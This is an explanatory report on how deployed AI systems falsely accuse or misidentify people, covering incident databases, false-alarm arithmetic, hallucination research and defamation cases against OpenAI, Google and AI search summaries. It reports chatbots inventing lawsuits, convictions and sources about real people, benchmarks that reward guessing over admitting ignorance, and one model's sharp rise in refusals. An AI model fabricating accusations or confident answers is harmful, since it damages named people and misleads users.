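# False accusations and misidentification by deployed AI systems: types of incident and how each one happens

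## Basic terms, the arithmetic of false alarms, and how incidents are recorded

Deployed AI systems sometimes produce false statements about people, mistake one person for another, or flag people for something they did not do. The consequences range from a wrong line in a chatbot's answer to months in jail. These systems include chatbots, search summaries, face recognition, fraud detectors, software meant to detect AI-written student essays, and scanners for weapons or illegal images. A system's developer is the organisation that builds it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it on the public, such as a police force or a benefits office. The two are often different.

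### Three operations

Some of these systems are generative, meaning that they compose new text or images. A plausible but false statement from a generative model is called a hallucination. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements by its chatbot Bard, including accusations of sexual assault, and a Delaware court has let the case proceed, according to *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods*. This entry is from a list of incidents maintained by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

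Other systems try to identify an unknown person by comparing a trace of them, such as a face on a camera, with stored records of known people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the case of Robert Dillon, whom Florida police reportedly arrested in 2024 after a false face-recognition match.

The third operation is classifying conduct, in which the system scores how closely a claim, an essay or a video frame resembles the conduct it is meant to detect. An algorithm at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions flagged housing benefit claims as high risk, and two-thirds of those it flagged over three years were legitimate. That figure comes from The Canary's *DWP algorithm wrongly forces over 200,000 people through benefit fraud investigations* (2024), which relays a Guardian report on official data.

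Generated accusations, bad matches and bad classifications are false in different ways. A generated accusation may describe an event that never happened. In a bad match, there was usually a real theft or assault, but the system linked the wrong person to it. In a bad classification, the system has the right person but treats innocent conduct as wrongdoing. The evidence that would clear someone therefore depends on the type of error. An alibi helps Dillon but not a benefit claimant whose identity nobody disputes.

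### From error to harm

The path from an error to the person it harms has five steps: input, output, recipient, decision and correction. In the housing benefit case, the input included each claimant's age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy. The output was a high-risk flag, the recipients were officials who check claims, and their decision was to investigate. The correction came only after officials had investigated the household and found nothing wrong. The Canary puts the cost of checks that saved no money at about £4.4m.

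Errors can occur at any of the five stages. A blurred photograph spoils the input before any algorithm runs. Recipients may trust the machine over other evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. The chain is shortest for chatbots, since the recipient can be anyone who types in a name, and the "decision" may just be an employer not calling back. Nobody in that chain has a duty to correct errors, and the person accused may never find out.

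An error that nobody acts on differs from an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "to people, property, or the environment where an AI system is implicated". Atherton and McGregor (2026) write in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that an incorrect chatbot answer is usually a product error or an "issue" if nobody relies on it. "Issue" is their term for a risk that has not yet turned into harm. A made-up court citation in a private draft is an issue that becomes an incident when a lawyer files it. The harm need not be grave, so an unjustified account suspension or short-lived damage to someone's reputation can qualify.

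Atherton and McGregor count a case as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a victim from paying a scammer. A built-in safeguard that works as designed usually does not count. By that logic, false fraud flags that a scheduled human review throws out would normally not be recorded in the database, however many there were.

### The arithmetic

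Matching and classifying systems generally work from a score. The threshold is the score above which the system reports a match or raises a flag. Four more quantities describe what follows:

- The base rate is how common the thing searched for is among all the cases examined.
- Sensitivity is the share of guilty cases that the system flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Each such case is a false positive.
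- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correctly flagged.

People mix up the last two constantly, and they answer different questions. The false positive rate concerns an innocent person who is about to go through the system: how likely is a flag? Precision concerns a person who already has a flag: how likely is it to be right? An investigator with a list of flagged names needs the second, and can calculate it from the others:

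precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 people, 1% of whom are guilty. It flags 90% of the guilty (its sensitivity) and 1% of the innocent (its false positive rate). That means it flags 90 of the 100 guilty people and 99 of the 9,900 innocent people. Of these 189 flags, 90 are correct, so its precision is about 48%. More than half of the people flagged are innocent, even though the detector clears 99% of innocent people.

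The same detector is right in 98.9% of all cases, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as "99% accurate". But a detector that never flagged anyone would be right in 99% of cases. When the base rate is low, overall accuracy is almost no help in judging whether a flag is correct.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row of the table below is the example just given, and the other two rows use invented but reasonable figures for the same 10,000 cases.

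| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Guilty flagged | Innocent flagged | Guilty missed | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 98% | 5% | 98 | 495 | 2 | 17% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 10 | 48% |
| Higher | 70% | 0.2% | 70 | 20 | 30 | 78% |

A higher threshold can never add flags, whether correct or false. It normally raises precision, because guilty cases tend to score higher than innocent ones, but here it also misses 20 more guilty cases. Which row is best depends on what a flag leads to, since an arrest is a much greater burden than a second look at a form. The deployer often chooses the threshold, and the people affected rarely know that a choice was made.

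The threshold has no effect on the base rate, and the base rate can swamp everything else. Keep the middle row's detector and let one case in ten be guilty: precision is 91%. At one in a thousand it is 8%. The formula can be rearranged to show why:

correct flags / false flags = (sensitivity / false positive rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

The first factor describes the detector, and the second describes the population it is used on. In the worked example they are 90 and 1/99, which gives slightly fewer correct flags than false ones. For nine in ten flags to be correct at a 1% base rate, with sensitivity still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.1%. This is why a tool that performs well on a hand-picked test set in which half the people are guilty can do badly when a deployer runs it on everyone.

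The Canary reports that 64% of the claims flagged by the housing benefit algorithm in its pilot contained fraud or error, but only about a third did in live use between 2020 and 2023. The live claims may have had a lower base rate than the pilot's, or the algorithm may have become worse at distinguishing legitimate claims from those with fraud or error. Precision alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. It is also not enough to calculate the false positive rate, which requires the number of legitimate claims that the algorithm did not flag. Because "fraud and error" includes honest mistakes, the share of flagged claimants who had committed fraud must have been smaller than a third.

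Accusations generated by a chatbot fit this scheme poorly because the user sees only a sentence, with no score and no threshold to adjust. One can still estimate what share of a model's statements about named people are false, but the result depends heavily on which people one asks about and how one asks. The next section covers the statistical theory of why such models hallucinate.

### How the databases collect cases

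Rates like these come from tests and audits. To study what happens to actual people, most researchers start with two public collections of incidents, which work very differently.

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Its director, McGregor (2026), recalls in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that "incidents" was chosen because "accidents" and "failures" left out intended harm and "hazards" did not describe events. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. People review it, and both people and software classify it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which just 123 named contributors had sent 4,932.

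The AI Incident Database records reports and incidents separately. Ten articles about one arrest are ten reports attached to one incident, and a later lawsuit or apology is added to the same incident. Editors label each incident with the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. Reports that describe only a risk go into a separate category called issues. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the database added this category after a backlog of such reports had built up in its review queue. The database held over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026, the incident numbering had reached 1618.

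The last 148 of those numbers date from May to July 2026, and Atherton sorts them into ten groups, none of them named for false accusation or misidentification. The closest groups are automated decisions and civil rights, with 8 incidents; privacy, identity and reputation, with 12; and failures in legal, journalistic and other formal records, with 19. The group of 8 includes Dillon's arrest, another wrongful arrest in Maryland, and the reported ban of more than 8,000 Discord users over harmless images. Atherton puts other relevant cases in different groups. For example, the chatbot Grok reportedly labelled a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake, and that incident is listed under political influence operations. Counting the false accusations therefore means reading the titles one by one.

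The second collection, the OECD's monitor, is almost entirely automatic. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service that handles over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, where harm has occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then label the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title, summary and tags from three of the articles. Finally, the system compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones on file and merges those that seem to concern the same thing.

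This produces far larger numbers. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,857 incidents and hazards in early November 2026 and about 19,533 by 2 December, an increase of some 27 a day. But the total includes much that is not an incident in the ordinary sense. Of the first 17 entries on the December list, six were hazards, including a forecast that AI might wipe out the value of the world's assets and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Four of the 17 were tagged "Reputational", the obvious place to look for false accusations, but all four concerned people using AI to fake images, voices or posts, rather than a system accusing someone by mistake.

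The monitor also tags each system's task, but the tags only roughly correspond to the three operations. Starbuck's case is tagged "Content generation", while the tag "Recognition/object detection" covers both matching and classifying. As a result, one record can combine different technologies and kinds of error. The OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* includes both a Baltimore student whom a camera system wrongly flagged as carrying a gun and a Tennessee grandmother whom police wrongly jailed for months on the basis of face recognition.

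### What the counts leave out

Most cases never reach an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters: someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and disclose it, and then a database has to pick up the report and find it within scope. False accusations are especially likely to fail at the second filter, because a claimant under investigation may not know that an algorithm selected her. The cases that do get through tend to involve a lawyer, a journalist or a large opposing company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Cases can also be recorded late. The Maryland arrest took place in June 2021 and entered the database five years later.

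Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. The mid-2026 batch has a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton searched for local coverage there, and he warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often incidents happen. A country may have no entries because nobody searched for incidents there.

California requires companies testing driverless cars to report every collision, which provides a rare measure of how many incidents press-based records miss. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the state's reports with a press-based incident database. The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22. The two series hardly moved together, with a correlation of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The press-based counts were therefore too low and a poor guide to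 whether collisions were becoming more or less frequent. There is no strong reason to expect press-based counts of wrongful arrests or fraud flags to be more reliable, since these are easier to hide than a crash.

The law doesn't provide a comparable register for them either. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has a mandate to publish the reports. California's rules for frontier AI developers cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so they would not cover a man jailed because of a mistaken match.

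Duplicates, by contrast, inflate incident counts. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a follow-up months later can become a new entry. The monitor also includes trend stories alongside individual cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and trend stories. The entry on Starbuck has a related flaw. It covers a court ruling about earlier statements, which would have been another report on an existing incident under the AI Incident Database's rules.

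Even a clean list of incidents would count events of very different sizes equally. Dillon's arrest is one incident, and so are the 8,000 Discord bans. The AI Incident Database lists the 200,000 housing benefit investigations as a single incident with five reports.

The hardest figure to find is the denominator, the number of uses, which is needed to turn a count of errors into a rate. Reported driverless car crashes in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the cars drove more than three times as far, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes an exponential increase in incidents, while the OECD monitor's front page says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, but neither measures the rate of harm per use.

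For false accusations, the equivalent of miles driven would be the number of face searches run, claims scored or essays scanned, but deployers seldom publish those figures. In the Discord case, we could calculate the system's precision if we knew the number of justified bans, and its false positive rate if we knew how many harmless images it checked. Without those numbers, the 8,000 wrongful bans could have come from an error-prone system or from a fairly accurate one checking an enormous number of images.

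## How chatbots invent accusations against real people

On 3 May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), an American gun-rights group, had filed against the attorney general of Washington State. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT described a lawsuit that did not exist, in which the foundation's founder, Alan Gottlieb, was suing Mark Walters, a real radio host who campaigns for gun rights. ChatGPT wrote that Walters "is accused of defrauding and embezzling funds from the SAF" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2024). According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT also told Riehl that Walters had been the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, had spent its money on himself, and had manipulated bank statements to hide it. Walters later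 sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI.

Riehl then asked for the complaint itself. ChatGPT gave him one paragraph and, when he pressed for more, the whole document with a wrong case number, according to Walters's account in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*.

A chatbot that cannot search can only answer from what it retained in training. OpenAI argued in court that the version Riehl used had no internet access and that its training data ended before the foundation filed its suit. If so, ChatGPT had no information about the real complaint to draw on. It could have declined to answer, but it wrote a fluent accusation instead, partly because of how developers train and grade these models and partly because of what Riehl asked for.

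### Why rare facts go wrong

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate the patterns in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. The training text has no labels showing which statements are true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a well-fitted base model will produce certain errors even if every sentence it learned from was correct.

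Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the same source as the training text and half plausible errors picked at random. The base model can act as a judge of this pile. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The judging error is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, and the generative error is the probability that a statement it writes is false. Then:

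generative error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the source. Both corrections tend to be small. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero. As a rule of thumb, then, the generative error is at least about twice the judging error.

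The inequality holds because each kind of mistake by the judge means the model puts some probability on errors. If the judge accepts an error, the model writes that error with probability above 1/|E|. If the judge rejects valid statements that are common in the source, a well-calibrated model must still give the rejected statements, as a group, roughly the probability they have in the source. The valid ones get very little of it, at most 1/|E| each, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of two arises because half the statements in the pile are valid and half are false.

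If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, judging whether a given date is correct is guesswork, with an error rate close to one half. Nearly every birthday the base model writes for that person will therefore be wrong.

One can estimate how many facts are missing like this by counting the facts that appear exactly once. This reasoning comes from a statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a bird survey are of species seen only once, about a fifth of the next sightings will probably be of species not yet on the list. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Most of these rare facts are presumably about people who are not famous.

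The result bounds false statements of every kind, so a wrong birthday counts the same as a false charge of rape, and it doesn't predict how often false accusations occur. A model can also avoid error by answering "I don't know", and chatbots go through a second stage of training that could teach them to do this. That training does not always work. Kalai and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates.

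### Half-familiar names

To decline to answer when it lacks the facts, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks them. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in two small Google models from that year, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, to look for features that were active for one group but not the other.

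The clearest ones sat in the middle layers. One was active on the name "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Changing these features changed the answers. On 100 questions about unknown entities, amplifying the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline almost every time, but it also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to make up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The model normally declined that question. The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by weakening the step that carries facts about a name forward to the point where the model writes its answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

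These models are far smaller than the ones people use in late 2026, and the questions concerned harmless facts, but the findings suggest who is most exposed. An unknown name can trigger a refusal, and a model has real facts to draw on for a very famous one. The risk should be highest for someone in between, whose name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but about whom the model lacks the facts. Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, fits that description, though there is no published record of what happened inside the model that accused him. Ferrando and colleagues excluded this middle group from their data by discarding every entity for which a model's answers fell between the two definitions.

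### The question supplies the charge

Chatbots give false answers about people when they lack knowledge, but whether a false answer is an accusation depends heavily on the question. If a user asks when someone was born, the likely error is a wrong date. If a user asks what someone was sued for and the chatbot accepts the premise, almost any fluent answer will include a lawsuit.

Riehl first asked for a summary of a legal complaint, and his question did not concern Walters. But a complaint has a defendant who is alleged to have done something wrong, so an invented complaint needs a name for that role. Names that often occur near the Second Amendment Foundation in the training text would be obvious candidates. A chatbot processes its own earlier answers together with each new question, so when Riehl asked for the text of the complaint, the input already included the invented case. ChatGPT generated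 the full document from its summary, so the two agreed, and a reader can easily mistake that agreement for corroboration.

Developers test for this weakness by asking questions that contain a false premise. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's test results from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 76.0%, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7%. Anthropic had made the questions harder than before, so these results overstate how often ordinary users would see such failures. They still suggest that a chatbot asked about a scandal that never happened can answer as if it were real.

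### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after the second training stage mostly because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore earns a higher score on average than answering "I don't know", even when the chance of being right is as small as the 1 in 365 chance of randomly guessing someone's birthday.

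One proposed remedy is to take points off for wrong answers on the main benchmarks. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its summary of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row below follows from the other three.

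| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 76% | 54% |

The older o4-mini ranks above the newer model on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, even though o4-mini was wrong almost three times as often. The newer model made fewer errors mainly by declining to answer. When it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time, and a user who sees only the answer can't tell whether it is right.

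The trade-off has continued in 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first among the models tested in factual recall on AA-Omniscience, another test of knowledge, but 15th on the part that measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting it doesn't know. In September, Anthropic reported that on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

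### Measurements on people

Few published tests focus on people. One is FActScore, in which a model writes biographies of notable individuals. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on its tests of that model, explains how the biographies were graded. OpenAI's o3 model listed every factual claim in a biography, then a copy of o3 with web access marked each claim as true, false or unsure. When the models being tested could not browse the web, OpenAI reported that 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 24.2% of o3's.

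That is a big drop, but it is measured per claim. A biography with 30 claims, each with a 3.7% chance of being wrong, would contain about one error on average. If the errors were independent, roughly two in three such biographies would have at least one. FActScore also gives a wrong graduation year the same weight as a false conviction. Its subjects are people with a public record, about whom models should be most accurate.

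The newest documents contain less about people. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) bases this on three sets of difficult prompts: ordinary fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had complained of errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. None of them tests claims about named individuals. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI gave "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test for that model, not even the number of questions. Models have almost certainly become more accurate about people since 2023, but it is hard to tell from what developers publish by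 how much and for which people.

The developers of Apertus, a family of fully open models built by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, ran the closest thing to a test for false accusations. Before releasing version 1.5, they checked by hand what happened when a user looked up a private person. In one test, testers used a two-stage prompt to try to get the model to respond as if a nonexistent lawsuit were real. In the other, they looked for biographies that were accurate enough to identify a real person but wrong about that person's life.

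*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) says that the models refused to write a biography in the vast majority of cases. The other answers carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be tied to a real person. The models almost always rejected an invented lawsuit in English, German, French and Italian, but not in Serbian written in Cyrillic, chosen as an example of a language with less training text. The team released the models anyway, judging them better than other common open models.

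Xu and colleagues give no counts for these tests, so readers can't calculate a failure rate, and a result in one language may not carry over to others. Still, safety tests done only in English may miss such failures. A model that rejects a made-up lawsuit for one user may accept it for another who asks in Serbian, and the person named can't control which language people use.

### Two lawsuits, and who read the claims

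ChatGPT made the false claims about Walters to one reader, Riehl, who did not publish them. Riehl asked his business partner, Brian Johnson, about the claims. Johnson suggested checking with Gottlieb, who told Riehl they were false.

Robby Starbuck's case against Google involves many more statements. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the July 2026 ruling that lets the case go forward, lists 22. On 14 August 2025 alone, Google's AI allegedly stated that at least eight women had accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct, harassment or assault, that he had been accused of raping a minor, and that he had falsely claimed to have served in the military. Later answers described an ex-wife who does not exist and a criminal conviction for violating a restraining order. An answer in October stated that he had shot a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck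 says that all of this, including the sources the AI cited, is fabricated, and Google does not contend that any of it is true.

The 22 statements Starbuck is suing Google over all date from August to October 2025, about a year and a half after Google merged its Bard chatbot into its Gemini system. Some news coverage, including Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), presents the suit as being about Bard. By Starbuck's account, Bard linked him to a white supremacist in 2023 and offered arguments for his execution when asked. That episode matters mainly because he complained about it at the time.

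It is much less clear who read the 22 statements. Starbuck describes two unnamed people who approached him after seeing something similar. One was a woman who asked about assault allegations, and the other believed Starbuck had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot made the same claim about the riot, and later dropped that case. He also mentions his children and colleagues. His largest figure comes from Google's AI, which allegedly "admitted" having given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

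Google objected that Starbuck wants the court to trust the AI's figure for its audience while rejecting what it said about him. The objection is strong because a chatbot does not ordinarily have access to records of other users' conversations, and a precise number produced on request is just what a hallucination would look like. When a defendant asks a Delaware court to dismiss a case at the outset, the court must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true if they are at all possible. Adams accepted the figure only for that reason, and Starbuck will need better evidence later in the case.

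### Disclaimers, fault and notice

The Georgia court had reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which Judge Tracie Cason decided for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. The media-law blog Inforrm summarises her three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover.

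The first reason rests largely on warnings. Cason wrote that ChatGPT "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says that a story may not be true and then tells it anyway. He argued that the warnings were general, while the accusation was specific and came from a product offered as a research tool. He also quoted Riehl's testimony that the material was "very convincing" and that he had begun to suspect Walters. Inforrm writes that Riehl recognised the error immediately, which seems to conflict with that testimony, although a plaintiff naturally quotes the passages that help his case. Nobody disputes that Riehl checked before he acted. An employer or a neighbour might not check, and usually couldn't ring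 the supposed victim of the fraud.

Fault is harder to prove. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court considered Walters a public figure, so he had to show that OpenAI knew the statements were false or likely to be false. He argued that OpenAI's own warnings showed it knew ChatGPT made things up, yet the company kept it running. Cason required evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false, and there was none. She did not find ordinary negligence either. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn say they showed that the company leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and works hard to warn users about those that remain.

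If a developer is at fault simply because it knows its model makes errors, then every chatbot developer is at fault for every false statement its chatbot makes about anyone. Requiring knowledge of the particular answer would mean that a developer that never looks at its chatbot's answers could hardly ever be at fault. OpenAI told the court that having people review every answer was not feasible.

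Once someone has written to the developer about a false claim, the developer knows about it and can be asked why the claim keeps appearing. Walters never requested a retraction, arguing that it would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth. Starbuck posted complaints on X in December 2023 and February 2024, tagging Google and its executives, and exchanged emails with a Google employee. He wrote to the company again on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the August letter.

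Adams treated this as an important difference from Walters's case. She also noted that Cason ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including testimony from OpenAI's expert that Walters did not rebut. The Delaware court had no evidence yet about which warnings Google showed to which users, so she declined to consider Google's disclaimers at this stage. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

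This does not mean Starbuck is likely to win. Adams had not seen the two letters and did not know which false claims they listed. If they complained about claims other than the ones at issue, they would be weaker evidence that Google knew about those at issue. She also did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted for the purposes of its motion that it can. Starbuck has, however, alleged more harm than Walters, who claimed no specific loss. Starbuck says that he fears an attack on his family and that the FBI is investigating several death threats against him.

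The two decisions are consistent because the facts differed. The Georgia claim, which failed, concerned a single wrong answer to a careful reader who had been warned about errors, with no complaint beforehand. The Delaware claim concerns repeated answers after a complaint, and it might succeed if Starbuck can prove who saw them and what Google knew. A private person would usually have to meet a lower standard of fault than either man, but would probably find it even harder to learn what a chatbot had told strangers.

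### Remedies and what they cost

Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams did not require him to, but it is a fair practical question, because a chatbot does not store its false claims as sentences that an engineer can delete.

The most general remedy is to train models to abstain. In the SimpleQA results, errors fell from 75% to 26%, but the model left half the questions unanswered. Some of those questions will be about people for whom a correct answer was possible. Apertus's 8-billion-parameter model also became much more likely to refuse. On a test of excessive caution, the share of prompts it refused rose from 3.6% to 81.5% over its later training stages, mostly when the developers trained it on preferences between answers. Xu and colleagues caution that some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so only the trend is meaningful.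 The test covers many kinds of request, not just questions about people, but it suggests that the good results on invented lawsuits may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse rather than fine judgement about facts.

Web search can supply facts the model lacks. It would probably have helped Riehl, who was asking about a real complaint. It helps less when the question is about a private person, because there is rarely a web page stating that someone has not been sued. OpenAI also notes that many programs built on its models don't use browsing. Even with search, a model can misread what it finds. A Munich court has already ruled on an error of this kind in an AI search summary. Such errors have more to do with mixing up documents than with missing knowledge. If Starbuck's allegations are right, a model can also invent the sources it cites.

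The bluntest option is a filter outside the model that blocks any answer containing a particular person's name. It works immediately, needs no retraining, and gives the developer something definite to do after a complaint. But the developer has to know about the problem first, so a filter could not have prevented the original answer to Riehl. It also blocks true statements about the person, including corrections for people who have heard the rumour and want to check it. A filter on the name of an activist such as Starbuck would also block answers about his public campaigns.

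A filter that matches only a name cannot distinguish between people who share it. A block on "Mark Walters" meant to protect the radio host would also stop answers about the footballer of the same name who played for Liverpool in the 1990s.

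## How AI search summaries pin one party's wrongdoing on another

A chatbot without search may invent a lawsuit because it has no facts to draw on. Search engines now offer retrieval-grounded answers, which should avoid this problem because a language model writes them from documents fetched for the question. Google offers two kinds: AI Overviews, which appear alongside the ordinary search results, and AI Mode, a separate section of the search engine that gives longer replies.

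False accusations in AI search summaries often come from entity conflation, where the summary merges facts about two different people or organisations into one description. Journalists or lawyers may have reported the wrongdoing accurately, but the summary attributes it to the wrong person or organisation.

### From query to links

To produce a retrieval-grounded answer, the system fetches web pages that seem to match a user's query, selects passages from them, and uses a language model to summarize the passages. It then attaches links to parts of the summary. The Berlin regional court LG Berlin II (2026) found in a trade mark case that AI Overviews and AI Mode both write a new text for every query, so a user can't count on getting the same answer twice.

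Suppose an honest publisher trades as Harrow Lane Press and a fraudulent business trades as Harrow Lane Directories. Someone searches for "Harrow Lane Press scam". There is probably no page explaining that Harrow Lane Press does not run a scam, so the best matches are pages that share most of the words, and those are about the directory business. The system then ranks passages by how closely they match the query's topic and wording, not by whether they are about the same firm. A passage from the middle of an article may refer only to "the company", with the name several paragraphs earlier in text the system did not select. The model therefore receives a question about one firm and a detailed description of fraud by another, and a summary that joins them looks like a good answer.

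The word "scam" matters here because it presupposes wrongdoing, as did the request for a legal complaint when ChatGPT accused Mark Walters. In a search, the word also influences which pages the model reads.

AI search summaries can confuse two parties even when their names aren't similar. An article about a fraud usually mentions victims, lawyers and investigators as well as the culprit. A court reporter's name appears on every article he writes about a trial, often just above a description of a crime. If the model mixes up the people in the article, it can describe the reporter as the defendant. This is more likely when someone searches for the reporter's name, because most of the results are about other people's crimes.

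The links in an AI Overview may seem to guarantee that the linked pages support the text, but they don't. According to LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, clicking a link symbol opens a box of search results that may be relevant to that part of the text, either as a reference or for further reading. An article about the directory business is highly relevant to a sentence about Harrow Lane and scams, but it is not evidence against the publisher.

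### Two publishers and another firm's scam

The Munich court's judgment of 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, describes one such error in detail. The claimants were a publishing house with 12 imprints, which sells through the online shop Verlagshaus24, and one of its companies, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. On 20 January 2026, a search for "Verlagshaus24" and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam") produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. A search six days later produced much the same answer in different words.

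When someone typed the company's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", which Google did not dispute. A person could therefore search for the two together without suspecting anything. Autocomplete draws on what other users have typed, so a few worried customers may be enough to make such a word appear as a suggestion.

Both overviews connected the magazine publishers with other firms, whose names the published judgment leaves out. The first described the publishers as luring customers into subscription traps, demanding money that customers had already paid, and changing names often to make themselves harder to trace. The second added that Verlagshaus24 billed people for "company entries" or "Premium Gold packages" on the basis of phone calls that had never taken place. The court traced these products to a law firm's article warning about a different business. Both overviews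 cited that article, which does not mention the publishers.

Google replied that customers had complained about the publishers, citing reviews and forum posts about subscriptions that people had paid for but not received, unjustified payment reminders, and changes of name and web address. The overviews may therefore have mixed real complaints about the publishers with another firm's fraud. Such a mixture is harder to spot than pure invention, because a reader who checks will find complaints that resemble part of it.

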